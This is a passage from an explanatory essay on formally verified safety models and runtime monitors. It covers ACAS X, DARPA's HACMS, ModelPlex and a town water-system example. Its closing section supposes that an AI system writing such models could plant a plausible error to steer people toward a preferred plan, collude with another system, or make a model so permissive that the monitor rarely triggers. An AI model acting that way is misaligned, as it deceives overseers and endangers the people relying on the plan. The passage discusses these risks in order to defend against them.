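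For a pilot who takes three seconds to react, the program found about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points), where the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The table's advice was not necessarily safe at the other 97.7%, which include points where no advice was provably safe.

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing and would pass safely through the other aircraft's altitude. The table is optimal according to its own model, but its advice is not to climb. The aircraft levels off, and a near collision follows about 20 seconds later. The main cause was the table's poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the designers began to improve.

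Many of the other counterexamples were less serious. The first proofs assumed that a pilot would follow the same advice forever, but ACAS X can issue new advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counted advice as acceptable if later advice could still correct it. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot's reactions. Those that remained were more worrying, because later advice might not be able to correct them. The designers used them to create difficult test cases.

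The second model also had gaps. It assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at a constant speed. The comparison covered only the points stored in the table, while the real system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification of the table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later removed the assumption about the intruder by treating the encounter as a game in which both aircraft can change course.

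ACAS X is an encouraging case for Dalrymple's approach, since the second model exposed real faults before the system went into service. But it is an unusually easy case, because everyone agrees what a collision is and the equations for how an aircraft climbs are old and well tested. A region that wanted to check its water plan the same way would have to build a second model of its residents, whose behavior is harder to predict.

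### HACMS and the limits of verified software

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme called HACMS to build vehicles whose software attackers could not take over. One test involved an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, which expert attackers could have taken over fairly easily when the project began. Engineers then rebuilt important parts of the software with formal methods and ran them on seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. The kernel keeps programs apart, so someone who takes over the camera's software can't use it to reach the flight controls.

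In 2015, a team of professional hackers tried and failed to break out of one part of the helicopter's computer system and disrupt its flight. They had six weeks and started with access to that part, which is more than real attackers could expect.

Ammann writes that the programme showed that formal methods can feasibly eliminate all exploitable bugs. But the attack was only a test, and a stronger team or a longer trial might have found something. A proof combined with a serious attempt to refute it is better evidence. But the proof applies only to software running on hardware that works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In one well-known kind of attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. A model in which memory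 changes only when a program writes to it leaves this out.

The proof for the helicopter has the same limit as the one for the Mars lander. It doesn't show that the helicopter will stay in the air in a storm.

### Checking the model while the plan runs

Nobody can be sure that a model is right, so it makes sense to keep comparing it with events. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives this comparison from the model. It starts with a model that engineers have already proved safe and uses a series of proof steps to turn it into a formula about two successive sets of readings. The formula is true only if the model allows the change between them. A small program evaluates the formula as the system runs. If the formula is false, something has happened that the model rules out, so the proof no longer applies and the program switches to a safe fallback action.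 A similar formula checks the controller's decisions before they take effect.

Take the town's storage tank, whose level must not fall below one metre. Suppose that in the model, the level can fall by at most 0.2 metres an hour and rise by at most 0.3. If h₀ is the level now and h₁ the level an hour later, the test is:

h₀ − 0.2 ≤ h₁ ≤ h₀ + 0.3

If the level drops from 3.0 to 2.6 metres in an hour, something is wrong. A pipe may have burst, or people may be using more water than the model allows for. The monitor doesn't have to identify the cause before it triggers the fallback, a supply from the neighbouring region that takes three hours to arrive. If the level keeps falling at 0.4 metres an hour, it will be at 1.4 metres when the supply arrives.

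Jeannin and colleagues similarly suggest that a program could check each piece of advice from ACAS X against the safe regions and replace it if necessary. They note that this gives strong guarantees as long as the assumptions of their model hold.

The fallback also makes the proof easier. Ammann explains that in a simplex architecture, a verifier only has to show that a simpler backup could still recover the system if it took over at the next step, not that the complicated controller is always safe. In the tank's model, the level can fall 0.6 metres during three hours of waiting, so the backup has to start while the level is at least 1.6 metres. The scheduler can continue at 1.9 metres, but at 1.7 the backup has to take over immediately, because another hour under the scheduler could bring the level down to 1.5.

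Now suppose a pipe bursts when the tank is at 1.9 metres. An hour later the level is 1.5, and the monitor detects the problem at once. But the backup supply takes three hours to arrive, and by then the level is down to 0.3 and the town has run short. The guarantee that ModelPlex provides for its fallback therefore assumes a limit on how far the world departs from the model. Engineers could have set the backup to start at a higher level, but only if they had anticipated bursts.

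Some plans have no fallback. A spacecraft descending towards Mars can't stop and wait for an engineer, and nobody can take back a message that millions of people have read. In other cases the obvious fallback is harmful. If the scheduler is switched off, the plants wear out, so the region needs people who still know how to run them.

A monitor can also miss an error. If lead gets into the water and the plant has no sensor for lead, the readings will still fit the model. The same is true if somebody has tampered with the sensors. Errors are also hard to detect in a very cautious model, because a model that allows almost any change will hardly ever conflict with events.

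Wrong probabilities are hard to detect for a different reason. No single event can refute the claim that a Working plant degrades in at most 3% of weeks. If the true figure is 5%, one plant will degrade on average about 2.6 times a year instead of at most 1.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over a year, the forty plants together would degrade about 104 times instead of at most 62, which would be hard to explain by chance. The region can discover this mistake because it has many similar plants, but it could not discover a wrong probability for an event that happens only once.

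Hatfield-Dodds thinks run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Engineers can reply that the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and that a monitor partly checks whether it is. This reply reasonably defends the method, though perhaps not the word "guarantee". Dalrymple and colleagues include monitors in their design for self-driving cars. If the car encounters conditions its model doesn't cover, a backup system takes over and has to meet only a smaller set of safety requirements.

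### What has to change when the model changes

When a monitor detects a problem, people have to revise the model, and some of the old proofs may no longer apply.

| Change to the region's model | What happens to the proof | What happens to the specification |
|---|---|---|
| The range for failure before repair narrows from 5–10% to 6–9% | It still holds, because it already covered every value in the new range | Nothing |
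| The same range widens to 5–12% | Somebody has to recalculate the limit, which rises from 0.59% to 0.71% | Nothing |
| The modellers add the substation that all the plants share | Every result that assumed independent failures needs a new proof | People have to decide whether a plant without power counts as Failed |
| The modellers add the river | Every plan that takes water from the river needs a new proof | People have to choose the lowest acceptable level |

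Proofs that use symbols in place of numbers are easier to reuse. Jeannin and colleagues left the pilot's reaction time and the strength of the aircraft's acceleration as variables, so they didn't have to prove the safe regions again for each new value. They still had to compare the regions with the table again, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten 48-core computers in the 2016 study.

Engineers may also rewrite a model without changing what it means. The ACAS X team had two descriptions of each safe region. One refers to every future moment, which is convenient in a proof, and the other uses explicit formulas that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this case to show how a safety proof can carry over from one description to another without being redone.

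Dropping an important assumption takes more work. When researchers let the intruder change course, they needed a different kind of model and new proofs.

Kolly and Segerie explain that Dalrymple wants to build models from small patches, each of which a single expert can fully understand. This should make revisions much easier to review. But a small patch can have large effects. For example, a single line linking two plants to a shared substation could raise the calculated probability that both fail within three weeks from one in 29,000 to as high as one in 170. The expert who understands the line may not know who relied on the earlier figure.

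Changing the specification takes human judgment as well as computing time. The residents who approved "no plant ever enters Failed" had not considered blackouts, so a program that translated their old rule into the new model would be guessing what they want. The old goal may have several reasonable translations, as with de Blanc's agent in its corridor.

The region also has to run its water system during the revision, when the old certificate no longer applies and the new one isn't ready. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes again, so that people can't run an outdated plan indefinitely. But a water system can't shut down for eight days, so the safe mode has to be acceptable for as long as the revision takes.

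Revising the model also gives the planner another chance to exploit it. In the earlier example, about five of the 100 plans are overrated. If people correct the model only for the plan that has just failed, the planner will pick another overrated one, and this could happen about five times before it picks a better plan. It would be safer to look for the cause of the error and check which other plans it affects.

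### When an AI system writes the model

AI systems would probably do much of this revision, and they may be unreliable themselves. In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help much with models until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He was too pessimistic about some models, since AI systems can now write useful ones for games and parts of power grids, but they have not produced anything like the model of a human body that he had in mind.

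Ammann expected more help from AI but did not want AI systems to write the models alone, because that would expose people to the systems' mistakes and possibly to deliberate deception. She would train narrow systems to assist human experts, who could still audit the result.

A deliberate error in the model would be much worse than a random one. In the example with 100 plans, random errors made the model overrate one plan in twenty. A dishonest author needs to make it overrate only the plan they want people to choose. They could do this by entering one wrong but plausible number or leaving out one rule. People might not notice, since programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study missed about half of the incorrect conditions they saw. If the same AI system wrote the model and searched for plans, it would also know which error to exploit.

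Using different systems for the two jobs makes this harder, though two systems trained on similar data might miss the same errors or cooperate. A second model from an independent team, like the one for ACAS X, would help more, especially if people made some of the measurements and kept them from the AI systems until both models had made their predictions. ModelPlex derives the run-time monitor's test from the model by proof, so an AI system can't quietly weaken the test alone. But it could write a model so permissive that the test almost never fails.

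The pressure to trust the AI system may be greatest just after something has gone wrong. Suppose the scheduler has switched itself off, tired crews are running forty plants by hand, and an AI system offers a corrected model with a valid proof. A careful review would take two weeks, but the engineers might reasonably approve the new model the same evening, because every day without the scheduler is also risky. A region can prepare by deciding in advance who may approve an emergency change and by keeping enough trained people to manage without the scheduler during the review.
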